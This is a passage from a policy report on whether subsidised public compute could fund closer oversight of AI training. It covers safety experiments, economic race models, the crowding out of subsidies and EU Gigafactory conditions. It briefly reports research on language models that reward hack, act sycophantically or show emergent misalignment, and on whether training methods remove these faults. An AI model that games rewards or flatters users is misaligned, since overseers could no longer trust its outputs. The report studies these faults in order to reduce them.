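One full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. Three of the four main models needed such a run, about 60,000 hours in total. That is too much for Gateway or for Rapid Access, a route for small companies that allows up to 20,000 hours, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The project would have needed Innovator, the next size of award, which offers 50,000 to 150,000 hours and whose last deadline was in January 2026. Tice and colleagues also credit support from Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference, so Isambard may have supplied only part of the total.

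Using the result takes much less compute than finding it, which is how the research route is supposed to work. In a later experiment, the researchers trained a nearly finished model on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, it chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen good examples throughout. If compute rises in line with the number of tokens, the extra training took fewer than 40 GPU-hours, not counting the work of writing the synthetic documents.

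The study is only loosely connected to oversight because no overseer model checks anything. At best, the method reduces the misbehavior an overseer would have to catch. Multiple-choice questions also can't show how a model would act during a long task, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are well behind the frontier.

### Training a model on its own checked answers

The other study is closer to oversight-heavy training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the AI Security Institute asked whether consistency training makes a model safer. In this method, a developer has a model produce or check several versions of an answer, then trains it on the result without human labels.

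Researchers took seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained a fault into each. The faults were reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reliance on a misleading pattern in the data. The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including one in which the model graded its own answers and another in which a small second model picked the best of three. They completed 602 runs in total.

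Reward hacking fell in 63 percent of the relevant runs and emergent misalignment fell in 72 percent. Sycophancy fell in only 25 percent and usually got worse. Africa and Mani suggest that a model's ways of cheating vary from one attempt to the next, so training for consistency disrupts them. Agreeing with the user is already consistent, so the training reinforces it.

More checking did not reliably help. With one candidate answer per question, the self-grading method reduced reward hacking by 22 points. With eight candidates, which take about eight times as much compute to generate, it had no effect. Most of the improvement also disappeared when Africa and Mani replaced half of an 8-billion-parameter model's training answers with ones from a 70-billion-parameter model. A subsidy that counted only the compute used for checking would have rewarded the less effective versions.

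Two methods seemed to work much better. Both train a model to respond to a misleading prompt as it would to a neutral one, and they reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs, by about 50 points on average. But the trained models scored only 26 to 28 percent on a general knowledge test where random guessing scores 25. They may have cheated less simply because they had lost most of their knowledge and could do less.

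The whole study was cheap. At the speeds Africa and Mani report for an 8-billion-parameter model, a run took two GPUs between 70 and 130 minutes. Runs with 70 billion parameters used four GPUs and took about three times as long. All 602 runs therefore needed roughly 1,900 to 3,500 GPU-hours, not counting tests and side experiments, and would fit in a single Gateway award. (Africa and Mani thank Isambard's operator but describe a cluster of H200 chips, which Isambard doesn't have, so some of the work may have run elsewhere.)

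They repeated the smaller experiments five times but ran the 70-billion-parameter ones only once for lack of compute. Those larger runs produced the study's most important result, which is about whether findings hold for larger models. Repeating them four more times would have taken about 2,200 to 4,200 GPU-hours, worth less than $10,000, a tiny amount for a national program.

Even if Isambard supplied all the computing for the main runs in both studies, those runs used only about 0.1 percent of what AIRR can provide in a year. Public oversight research is probably kept small by the size of individual awards, the priorities of the calls and the number of researchers who want to do this work, not by a lack of capacity.

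### General-purpose models trained with public help

Governments have also used public machines to train complete language models. Supervision has been a small part of this work, because the main aims are to support national languages, make models open and reduce dependence on foreign companies. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, for example, describes training British models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish.

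Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is among the largest of these models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center trained versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using the public supercomputer Alps. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the larger version needed about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.5 million GPU-hours at the rate used earlier. A European consortium trained EuroLLM-9B, a 2024 model, on 4 trillion tokens using Spain's MareNostrum 5, which would have needed about 150,000 GPU-hours at the same rate.

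In the United States, the closest equivalent comes from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. Ai2 trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, without a public supercomputer, but NSF and Nvidia have promised $152 million for its future open models. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. In December, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 after another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs.

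The table compares these with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published its GPU-hours in unusual detail.

| Model | Source of compute | GPU-hours | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | EU public machine | about 150,000 (estimate) | training on example answers |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public machine | about 4.5 million (estimate) | probably under 1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | nonprofit | about 1.5 million | at least 7% |
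| DeepSeek-V3 | company | 2.8 million | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, including V3 | company | 2.9 million | about 5% |

The figure for Apertus is inferred from the amount of data. Its developers used a few million examples in post-training, very little compared with the 15 trillion tokens used in pretraining. They scored the model's answers with an existing grading model and, on contested subjects, with an AI judge that followed a written charter of Swiss values. This counts as supervision by overseer models, but commercial developers had been doing similar things for years.

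Olmo's share is higher mainly because Ai2 wanted a model that reasons at length. Much of its reinforcement learning used math and programming problems that software can check, so most of the compute went to generating the model's attempts rather than judging them. The same is true of commercial reasoning models. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. Post-training shares therefore set only an upper limit on the compute developers use for oversight, which none of these developers reports separately.

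On this evidence, public support has not led to closer supervision than is usual in commercial practice, and there is little reason to expect it to. These teams have less money than frontier developers and want a competitive model, so they also have a reason to limit spending on checking. No funder seems to have asked them to do more of it.

But the open models have also helped safety research. Tice and colleagues used Olmo models to write some of their synthetic documents and followed Ai2's published recipe for post-training. They could also start from another team's open model, which saved them a full training run. A company that keeps its data and recipes secret can't provide this kind of help.

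### Do the results hold for larger models?

Africa and Mani's experiments give reason to doubt the research route's assumption that results from small models carry over to larger ones. On models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the five methods that train on selected or revised answers reduced reward hacking in 58 percent of runs. On models of 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in none of ten runs, and the rate rose by 23 points on average.

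Other results improved with model size. The same methods reduced emergent misalignment in all ten large runs, compared with 61 percent of the smaller ones. So the small-model results overstated some of the effects seen in large models and understated others.

Size may not explain the whole reversal. Africa and Mani trained the larger models at a lower learning rate and for more passes through the data, and a fault reinforced by longer training may be harder to remove. Ten runs on two closely related models is also a small sample. Africa and Mani call the result exploratory, but it gives good reason to repeat any promising small experiment on a larger model before relying on it.

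Evidence also suggests that some methods carry over from small models to a company's own training. In inoculation prompting, a developer asks for a bad behavior during training, so that the model treats it as following an instruction and is less likely to adopt it as a general habit. Researchers showed in October 2025 that this worked on fairly small models. The following month, Anthropic reported that the technique also worked in experiments with its own training environments and that the company had started using it to train Claude.

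Large companies have also taken an interest in work like Geodesic's. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites a March 2026 OpenAI post on how far the effects of such training extend and a related Anthropic post from May. Both appeared within months of Tice and colleagues' paper, which suggests that outside findings can reach frontier developers quickly or that the companies were already working on the same idea.

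*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using debate or similar protocols in production. Companies may use them privately, since they publish little about how they train their best models. But it is plausible that developers would adopt inoculation prompting before debate, because changing a prompt or adding documents costs little and is easy to try, whereas debate changes the whole training process.

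Debate is also likely to transfer less reliably, because it depends on how capable the overseer is relative to the model it supervises. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites earlier research finding that weak models can judge stronger ones in some conditions but not in others. A result from one pair of small models may not apply to a pair with a different gap in ability, even with the same methods and tasks.

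Researchers could test this on public machines by repeating experiments at several model sizes. With the same 550 billion tokens, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tice and colleagues' experiment would take about 200,000 GPU-hours per model, or 600,000 for the three full runs. One of UKRI's largest awards, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would be enough to do that twice. If the training text were increased in proportion to the model's size, each model would take about 2 million GPU-hours, more than any award on Isambard allows. Neither version would reach the frontier, but a trend across several sizes is better evidence than a result from a single small model.

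### What companies and charities offer

Outside safety researchers can also get compute from private sources. The table converts several offers into H100-hours at $2 per hour. These conversions tend to overstate how much compute the companies offer, because providers usually value credits at their own, higher prices.

| Offer | Approximate H100-hours | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | up to 10,000 per project | chip time |
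| Thinking Machines | up to 25,000 per project | credits for a training service |
| Center for AI Safety | 220,000 a year, shared | chip time |
| Alignment Project | 3.3 million in total | AWS credits |
| Nvidia pledge to Britain | 25 million a year, shared | chip time through cloud companies |

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Its training service, Tinker, lets researchers adjust a model without managing the hardware. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gives researchers outside industry free time on 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip (*Compute Cluster*). The cluster has only about 0.4 percent of AIRR's capacity, but it exists specifically for safety research.

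Nvidia's offer is far larger. In October 2026, the company pledged $50 million of computing a year for five years to British research on AI safety and security, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Recipients include Imperial College London and groups led by Oxford and University College London. At $2 an hour, the yearly amount equals nearly half of AIRR's capacity and is probably many times what safety researchers now use on it. But Nvidia intends it mainly for work on AI agents. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) mentions testing agents and finding ways to reduce their risks, which need not involve supervising a model's training.

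Researchers often combine public chips with company credits. For the inoculation paper, Geodesic trained its models on Isambard and used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and judge the results. Africa and Mani also used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. The company models were more capable judges than these researchers could have built.

Under this arrangement, research on overseer models depends partly on the companies whose products the researchers may criticize. A company can also change or withdraw a model mid-project, which makes the results harder to reproduce. An open overseer model on a public machine avoids both problems but is usually less capable.

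Research on overseeing frontier models depends more on access to the models than on compute. A university with a million GPU-hours and unlimited credits still can't add an overseer to OpenAI's or Anthropic's next training run. The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to leading models, which helps it test them, but researchers need a developer's cooperation to find out whether an oversight method works during frontier training.

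## Would cheaper compute lead developers to spend more on oversight?

Cheaper compute alone probably wouldn't lead frontier developers to put a larger share of their resources into oversight, and it could make their systems less safe. Reserving chips for oversight is more likely to work, but a large developer can cancel much of the effect by spending less of its own money on oversight. Subsidies are more promising when they go to small developers and research groups, or when they pay only for oversight beyond what a developer already does.

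No government seems to have given a frontier developer subsidized compute for oversight-heavy training. The evidence comes from economic models, whose numbers are illustrations and not forecasts, and from research subsidies in other industries.

### How a developer splits its compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built the economic model that addresses the question most directly. Developers compete to create an advanced AI system and buy compute at a price r per unit. Each one uses an amount X_p to improve the system's performance and an amount X_s to make it safer:

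p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to get twice the result.

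The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. At θ = 1, a developer that doubles performance without adding safety compute halves its safety odds. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety. θ can be negative for products that sell only if they are safe, which may be true of self-driving cars.

Each developer's chance of winning the contest, q, is its share of total performance, so two equally capable developers have a 50 percent chance each. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, nobody gets the prize and each developer pays a cost d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

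σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(X_s + X_p)

where σ is the probability that there is no disaster. In the main version any developer can cause one, so σ is the product of their individual probabilities of safety. In an alternative version only the winner can.

The formula reflects the two reasons given earlier for underspending on safety. Safety work also protects other people, whose losses are not included in d, and extra performance reduces rivals' chances of winning.

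### Why more compute can mean less safety

Substituting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

s = (A / B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The odds improve only if α is greater than θβ. If α is smaller, the extra safety work doesn't make up for the extra difficulty of controlling a more capable system.

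The table shows what happens with α = β = 0.5.

| θ | Safety odds after doubling all compute | Safety compute needed to hold the odds steady when performance compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 times as high | 1.41 times as much |
| 1 | unchanged | 2 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.84 times as high | 2.83 times as much |

Suppose two developers each have safety odds of four to one, so the probability that neither causes a disaster is 64 percent. If both double all their compute, that probability rises to about 68 percent at θ = 0.5 but falls to about 59 percent at θ = 1.5. Neither becomes more likely to win, because their performance rises equally.

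Developers can also change how they split their compute when the price changes, so this algebra isn't enough to predict their behavior. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked for an equilibrium, in which no developer gains by changing its own split. With identical developers, they found the same threshold. A safe outcome becomes more likely with a higher compute price if θ is greater than α/β, and with a lower price if θ is smaller. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its equations and abstract match the version given here.) A general discount on compute would therefore make a safe outcome less likely where capable systems are much harder to make safe.

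There is no good estimate of θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite research on earlier language models in which harmlessness improved with model size about as fast as helpfulness, which would suggest a low value. Engels's oversight games suggest a higher one, since oversight succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger. θ probably also depends on the problem, and may be lower for faults that customers notice.

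### Which developer gets the discount

A government that gives chips to one developer changes the balance of the race as well as the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough discount for a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain. Rivals can't keep up, so the favored developer no longer has to put most of its compute into performance and can do plenty of safety work. A modest discount can do harm because it may intensify the race without ending it. Unless θ is low, the probability of a safe outcome first falls and then rises as the discount grows.

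Public compute programs are far too small to provide a decisive subsidy at the frontier. The result also assumes that developers want performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would use some of the cheaper compute to go faster even if it had no rivals.

If the government can afford only a modest discount, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and the government can halve the price for either or both. If either developer can cause a disaster, both are willing to invest in safety at low θ, but a discount for the leader would lead the laggard to skimp on it, so it is better to help the laggard. At high θ, close competition makes both developers skimp on safety, so it is better to help the leader extend its lead. At the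 highest values of θ in the example, it is best to help neither. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better than helping the laggard whenever θ is greater than −1.

Jensen and colleagues found that when developers disagree strongly about how difficult safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the one that expects safety to be difficult. When one developer is only somewhat more careful, subsidizing it can be the wrong choice, because its less careful rival may cut a lot of corners to catch up. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, the careful one gives up less safety in response. The rule for strong disagreements also fails if any developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

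Jensen and colleagues wrote a program to test these claims rather than proving them mathematically. The program repeatedly updates each developer's best response to its rival until neither changes. They ran it for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. The claims are therefore fairly reliable within the ranges they tried, but could have exceptions elsewhere.

The economic model's assumptions are a bigger worry. In the model, developers know everything about one another, make only one decision and can't leave the race. Compute is also their only input, so where human experts are the main expense, cheaper chips would encourage oversight less than the model implies.

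### Discounts with conditions

The same three researchers went on to study more targeted policies, which they summarize in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. They compare three interventions with an ordinary compute subsidy that developers can use as they like:

- a discount only on the resources a developer uses for safety research
- a discount on everything a developer buys, if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold
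- a penalty for developers that fail to meet the threshold

Safety-only discounts, certification and penalties all generally promote safety better than the ordinary subsidy. Certification and penalties can be much more effective and cost-effective than the safety-only discount.

Certification works better than picking a developer with a good reputation because the auditor judges how safe the developer will be after it receives the subsidy. A careful developer therefore can't take the discount and then relax its standards to race harder. But the auditor has to predict how safe an advanced system will be, which is much harder than counting chips.

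Developers might even welcome penalties for carelessness. Each may want everyone to be careful but be unwilling to go first, and penalties give it some assurance that its rivals will be careful too. Han, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that excessive penalties can suppress innovation. Rewarding developers that follow safety measures avoids that problem, but in several of their scenarios it also speeds up development, which is a drawback if faster development is itself dangerous.

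A grant of public chips for oversight most resembles the safety-only discount, but the discount makes every additional hour of safety compute cheaper, while a grant provides only a fixed number of hours. A developer that already uses more safety compute than the grant provides may not change its behavior at all.

### When public money replaces private money

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on oversight, and a government gives it an earmarked subsidy of $30 million in compute, which it may use only for oversight. The developer runs $30 million of its existing checks on the public chips and moves the $30 million this frees up to capability research. It has kept to the terms but does no more oversight than before.

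Economists call this displacement, or crowding out. Additionality, the amount of oversight that would not have happened without the subsidy, is zero in this example.

The outcome can be worse than wasted money. Suppose the developer in the example also spends $900 million on performance, and that safety follows Jensen and colleagues' formula with α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5.

| Developer's own money moved to performance | Total spent on oversight | Total spent on performance | Change in safety odds |
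|---|---|---|---|
| none | $130 million | $900 million | +14% |
| $15 million | $115 million | $915 million | +6% |
| $30 million | $100 million | $930 million | −2% |

With full displacement, the government in effect pays for a more capable system with the same amount of checking, so the safety odds fall slightly for any θ above zero.

A developer could instead use the freed money to serve customers, which wouldn't speed up research directly. But Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. If the freed $30 million were split the same way, at least about $22 million would go to research, model development, internal use and free users.

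A developer can most easily substitute a grant for its own safety spending when the grant is small relative to that spending. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's safety work uses about $1.2 billion of compute a year. An oversight grant of $50 million would be about 4 percent of that, so Anthropic could absorb it without doing any additional safety work. It might not, since some managers treat an outside grant as extra money for the team that won it, but a government can't rely on their doing so.

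If the grant is larger than what a company already spends on oversight, at least part of it has to go to additional oversight. A small company that was spending $5 million on oversight and then uses $30 million of compute earmarked for it must be doing at least $25 million more oversight than before.

A government can also reduce displacement by matching only what a developer spends above a baseline. Suppose it gives the same developer $1 of compute for every $1 the developer spends on oversight beyond its current $100 million. If the developer spends $100 million or less, it gets nothing. To receive $30 million of compute, it has to spend $130 million of its own, which brings total oversight to $160 million. Each additional dollar of oversight costs the developer 50 cents, so it has a reason to buy more. A developer that doesn't think extra oversight is worth even half price will decline,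 but then the government spends nothing.

Matching works less well if the baseline is too low. A developer that had already planned to raise its oversight spending to $130 million could spend $115 million, collect $15 million of compute and do exactly the oversight it planned. This is a serious problem because budgets in the industry grow so fast. If a developer's compute spending quadruples in a year and the share for oversight stays the same, its oversight budget goes from $100 million to $400 million without any extra effort. A baseline set as a share of training compute would handle growth better than a fixed sum.

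### What research subsidies did in other industries

Other industries offer direct evidence on displacement, and in several studies large companies responded less than small ones. In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014), Bronzini and Iachini studied a program in northern Italy that scored companies' research proposals and funded those above a cutoff. They compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which should have been similar apart from the money. Overall, the subsidy had no significant effect on investment. Small companies increased their investment by roughly the amount they received, but larger ones did not.

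Lach found a similar pattern among Israeli manufacturers in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (2002). Subsidies led small companies to spend much more of their own money on research but had no significant effect on large ones. Most of the subsidy money went to large companies, so the average effect was small and not statistically significant.

However, grants to small companies don't always increase total research spending. Wallsten (2000) found that companies in the American Small Business Innovation Research program cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar of grant. Officials who want their program to look successful tend to choose promising projects, and companies would have paid for many of those anyway.

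Unlike a fixed grant, tax relief usually lowers the cost of doing more research. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2023) examines companies near a size limit for more generous British tax relief. Those that qualified did considerably more research and produced more patents. These were again fairly small companies, which often struggle to borrow for research, so the effect on a frontier developer would probably be weaker.

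In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a tax credit of this kind for AI safety research. They argue that it would make safety work profitable without making capability research unprofitable, and so avoid the objection that regulation puts American companies at a disadvantage. They also suggest recovering tax benefits from unsafe developers and using the money for public safety programs. A credit would reach developers that have no use for a government supercomputer, but it would also reward companies for relabeling other expenses as safety research. In a 2021 study of a Chinese tax cut for companies that spent enough on research, Chen and colleagues estimated that relabeled expenses made up about a quarter of reported research spending.

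The line between oversight and ordinary development is at least as unclear as the line around research, so any developer could probably describe some of its existing work as oversight.

This evidence favors the research route over the frontier route, because a university group or a small company may be able to run a large experiment only with free chips. Frontier developers can run any oversight they consider worthwhile if they are willing to take the chips from other work.

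### What if every developer did more safety work?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines what might happen if a government solved the displacement problem and every frontier developer put more of its compute into safety. The scenario has three racing developers. It begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer starts with the split used in Gan's compute-allocation model, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety, and the whole period takes 18 months. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe is again an assumption, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

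In the scenario, raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe to 53.6 percent. That is a large improvement, but developers cancel some of it by racing faster, increasing their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. Safety research gradually builds up knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous. When that knowledge grows faster, a developer gains less by waiting for more of it, while the reward for finishing first stays the same.

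Gan's other simulations suggest that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, so faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction.

The risk is far lower if a common rule also limits the share of compute that goes to capability research. With the same 25 percent safety share and the rule that is best for the developers jointly, the probability of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. Nearly all of that improvement comes from going slower, since the probability under the rule is 5.8 percent even with the original 5 percent safety share.

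But this rule is extreme: with 5 percent of compute in safety, it leaves 0.06 percent for capability research and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. If the rule can extend the period by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent, only moderately lower than the 53.6 percent from extra safety work alone. The choice between funding extra safety work and limiting speed is therefore closer than it appears from the 4.1 percent figure.

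Raising the safety share only to 10 percent has a smaller effect, leaving the risk at 67.5 percent. Even this would be expensive to subsidize, because another 5 percent of Anthropic's compute alone would cost about $2 billion a year, several times the planned public spending at the Gigafactories.

A subsidy for oversight might do more good before the most dangerous models exist than during their training. In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan holds capability research at 50 percent and takes the extra safety compute from customers. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the risk to 57.7 percent. A plan that takes the same amount from customers but does more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects every later system.

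These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan assumes that half of the original rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so multiplying the safety share by five speeds up learning by only about 60 percent. A subsidy would do more if oversight improved faster with compute. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of what developers maximize. At a 25 percent safety share, the other 75 percent of compute goes to capability research and none goes to serving customers. Real developers need revenue, so they would probably speed up less than this.

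Gan imposes the higher safety share on everyone without examining whether a subsidy could achieve it. Gan also uses the same result to judge what the safety audits in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could do. The modelled developers keep the same research share throughout, whereas real developers would adjust theirs as they learned about their rivals and the dangers.

The number of developers may also determine whether extra resources help. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe when there are few companies, but more likely to when there are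 many. The effect reverses once there are so many competitors that companies keep racing even though they expect to lose more than they gain from AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore attribute the danger of a general subsidy to the market, while Jensen and colleagues attribute it to how hard it is to make capable systems safe. Both could be right, and there is no reliable estimate of where the industry stands on either measure.

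University of Chicago Harris School (2026) reports that Dziuda favors policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. According to the same research, a government project that builds advanced AI cautiously has merit because private developers may become more careful in response. Such a project would need much larger public computers than exist today.

### Everyday errors and the companies that use AI

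Subsidies look more promising when unsafe behavior costs companies money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer and several competing companies that use its AI. Suppose the companies are travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each mistake loses an agency money or damages its reputation, so the agencies pay for extra safety training. The developer also invests in safety because a safer AI lets it charge higher fees. But it may invest less than would be best for the industry because it doesn't collect the full benefit.

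In Tsoy's model, a subsidy for safety training increases the total amount of it if the subsidy goes to the right recipient. If the avoidable accident rate falls with the square root of the amount of safety data, then by Tsoy's formula, halving the cost of safety work makes a company do 59 percent more of it. A company that spent $10 million would then do about $15.9 million worth, with the government paying half. The government's $7.9 million buys $5.9 million of additional safety work, or about 74 cents per dollar, and avoidable accidents fall by about 21 percent.

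The figures apply to a discount on every unit of safety work, not a fixed grant. Tsoy also assumes that safety training doesn't make the AI less useful, and excludes catastrophic risks. The result therefore covers errors that already cost companies money, but not the ones where the case for public money is strongest.

Displacement can happen between companies as well as within one. In Tsoy's model, agencies do less safety training when the developer does more. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety work in total. If the developer provides 40, the agency adds 60. If a subsidy leads the developer to provide 70, the agency adds only 30, and the total is still 100. The subsidy makes the AI safer only if it raises the developer's contribution above 100. So while agencies are still doing some of the work, a modest subsidy raises the total only if it goes to them. Once they have stopped,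 it should go to the developer.

Regulation can cause a similar shift. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a minimum safety standard that applies only to companies that adapt a developer's AI. A weak standard can reduce safety because the developer can do less, knowing that its customers must make up the difference. In one example, two of three products ended up less safe than with no standard. Suitable standards for both the developer and its customers avoid the problem. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions about costs and competition. A compute program that helps small companies check the AI they adapt could conceivably also lead the developer to do less on safety.

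Subsidies for adapting AI don't always benefit consumers either. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* looks at product quality, not safety, in a market with one developer and two companies that adapt its AI. In its model, compute subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and preparing data are already fairly cheap. As compute gets cheaper, a previously ineffective subsidy can start to work.

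## What conditions could be attached to public compute, and who would accept them?

Governments already attach conditions to public compute, but no major program is known to require closer supervision of a model during training. In the EU, at least, officials could add such a condition without a new law. Mid-sized companies and universities would probably accept it. Frontier developers would probably accept only very light conditions, which tend to have little effect.

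### The Gigafactory tender

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026) list the duties of the consortia that will build and run Europe's AI Gigafactories. A consortium must comply with data protection law and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It must also keep the site's own operating data in the EU and screen everyone who asks to use the machines.

The screening rule covers the whole facility, although public buyers will pay for only a small part of it. If an American cloud company rents thousands of chips at a site and resells the time, its customers are screened too. EuroHPC justifies the rule as protecting security and public order. This sets a precedent for conditions that apply to private users, but the rule screens those users without restricting how they train models. The EU would probably also need a security argument to impose an oversight duty on them, for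 example that a poorly supervised model could attack other computer systems.

Each site will also have a Public Governance Body, made up of the European Commission and the countries that fund the site. Changes of ownership or strategic purpose need its approval, as do access agreements with non-EU organizations that raise security concerns. It monitors the types of user at the site and can suggest stricter eligibility checks. Its listed powers do not include telling users how to train a model.

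The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and document how they trained them. But it doesn't specify how much of the training an overseer should check, and it exempts models that researchers develop solely for science. Its duties apply whether or not a developer uses public compute, so repeating them in the tender adds little.

Public buyers will get some safety tools through what EuroHPC JU calls "Layer 3", a set of ready-to-use AI services that includes guardrails (software that blocks unsafe or unlawful outputs) and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. At first, Layer 3 will take half of the publicly purchased time at medium sites and 40 percent at large ones, or about 44 percent overall if prices are similar. EuroHPC intends these services mainly for public bodies and small companies that use finished models,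 so they wouldn't make anyone's training safer. However, later contracts can change how the time is divided, and a government could then ask operators to host overseer models that any user can call during training.

The tender's minimum requirements and technical criteria impose no obligations on how users supervise a model during training. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), which gives the sites their legal basis, imposes none either. The outline of the model contract in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of June slides that EuroHPC describes as preliminary, also contains no such obligations.

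### Duties in the research programs

Users of the EU's AI Factories pay nothing for computing time. In return, according to EuroHPC JU, they generally agree to acknowledge the computer in their publications, contribute to events that publicize results and submit a final report. NAIRR users must make their research products openly available, and Horizon accepts American companies only if they publish. In Britain, the AIRR calls described earlier favor certain subjects and types of applicant but don't prescribe how models are supervised. A team in any of these programs could apparently train a model with no overseer and still meet its obligations.

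EuroHPC could start by asking users to list, in their AI Factory reports, the GPU-hours they spent generating a model's attempts, judging those attempts and running trials that failed. This would take a team perhaps an afternoon and would produce a breakdown of compute use that hardly anyone publishes today.

### Schemes that support model developers directly

Japan's economy ministry started GENIAC in 2024 to help domestic organizations develop foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. It pays part of their compute costs and expects them to share what they learn with other developers. Sharing is hard to enforce strictly, because a developer can present its results and leave out the most useful details. There seems to be no public case of a developer losing support for sharing too little.

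South Korea has been tougher. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and offered them support, including chips and data. The teams had to develop their own models instead of adapting foreign ones, and the ministry drops teams after regular evaluations. In January 2026, it dropped Naver Cloud, a unit of one of the country's largest technology companies, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. It also dropped NC AI for scoring too low.

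The Naver decision shows that a government can enforce a condition against a prominent domestic company. But the condition was unusually easy to check, because outsiders could compare the published model with Qwen. They couldn't have told from a finished model whether its developer had acted on an overseer's warnings.

The Chinese cities set lighter conditions. Shenzhen covers up to half of a company's compute costs and can make the company pay the rest by reimbursing only part of each bill. Beijing directs its money to companies that work on large models. Neither condition concerns supervision. China's national rules require safety assessments for many public AI services but, like the AI Act, apply whether or not a company has received a subsidy.

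### Who could add a condition in Europe

Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, EuroHPC's Governing Board decides the conditions for using the Union's share of Gigafactory time. It can also write special access rules for projects it considers strategic, and these could include AI training with close oversight. Such a decision needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55 percent of the participating member states, representing 65 percent of their population.

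The regulation also lets EuroHPC give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, chosen through a competition. Winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. This arrangement already trades compute for a public benefit, and EuroHPC could award points for a good oversight plan in the next competition. An earlier EU contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, shows what officials currently look for. Tech Jack Solutions reports that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won it with the goal of building an open-source model that runs on European infrastructure and complies with the AI Act from the start.

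National governments could set their own conditions on the compute time they buy and pass on. According to EuroHPC JU's outline of the model contract, public buyers may allocate or resell the time they purchase.

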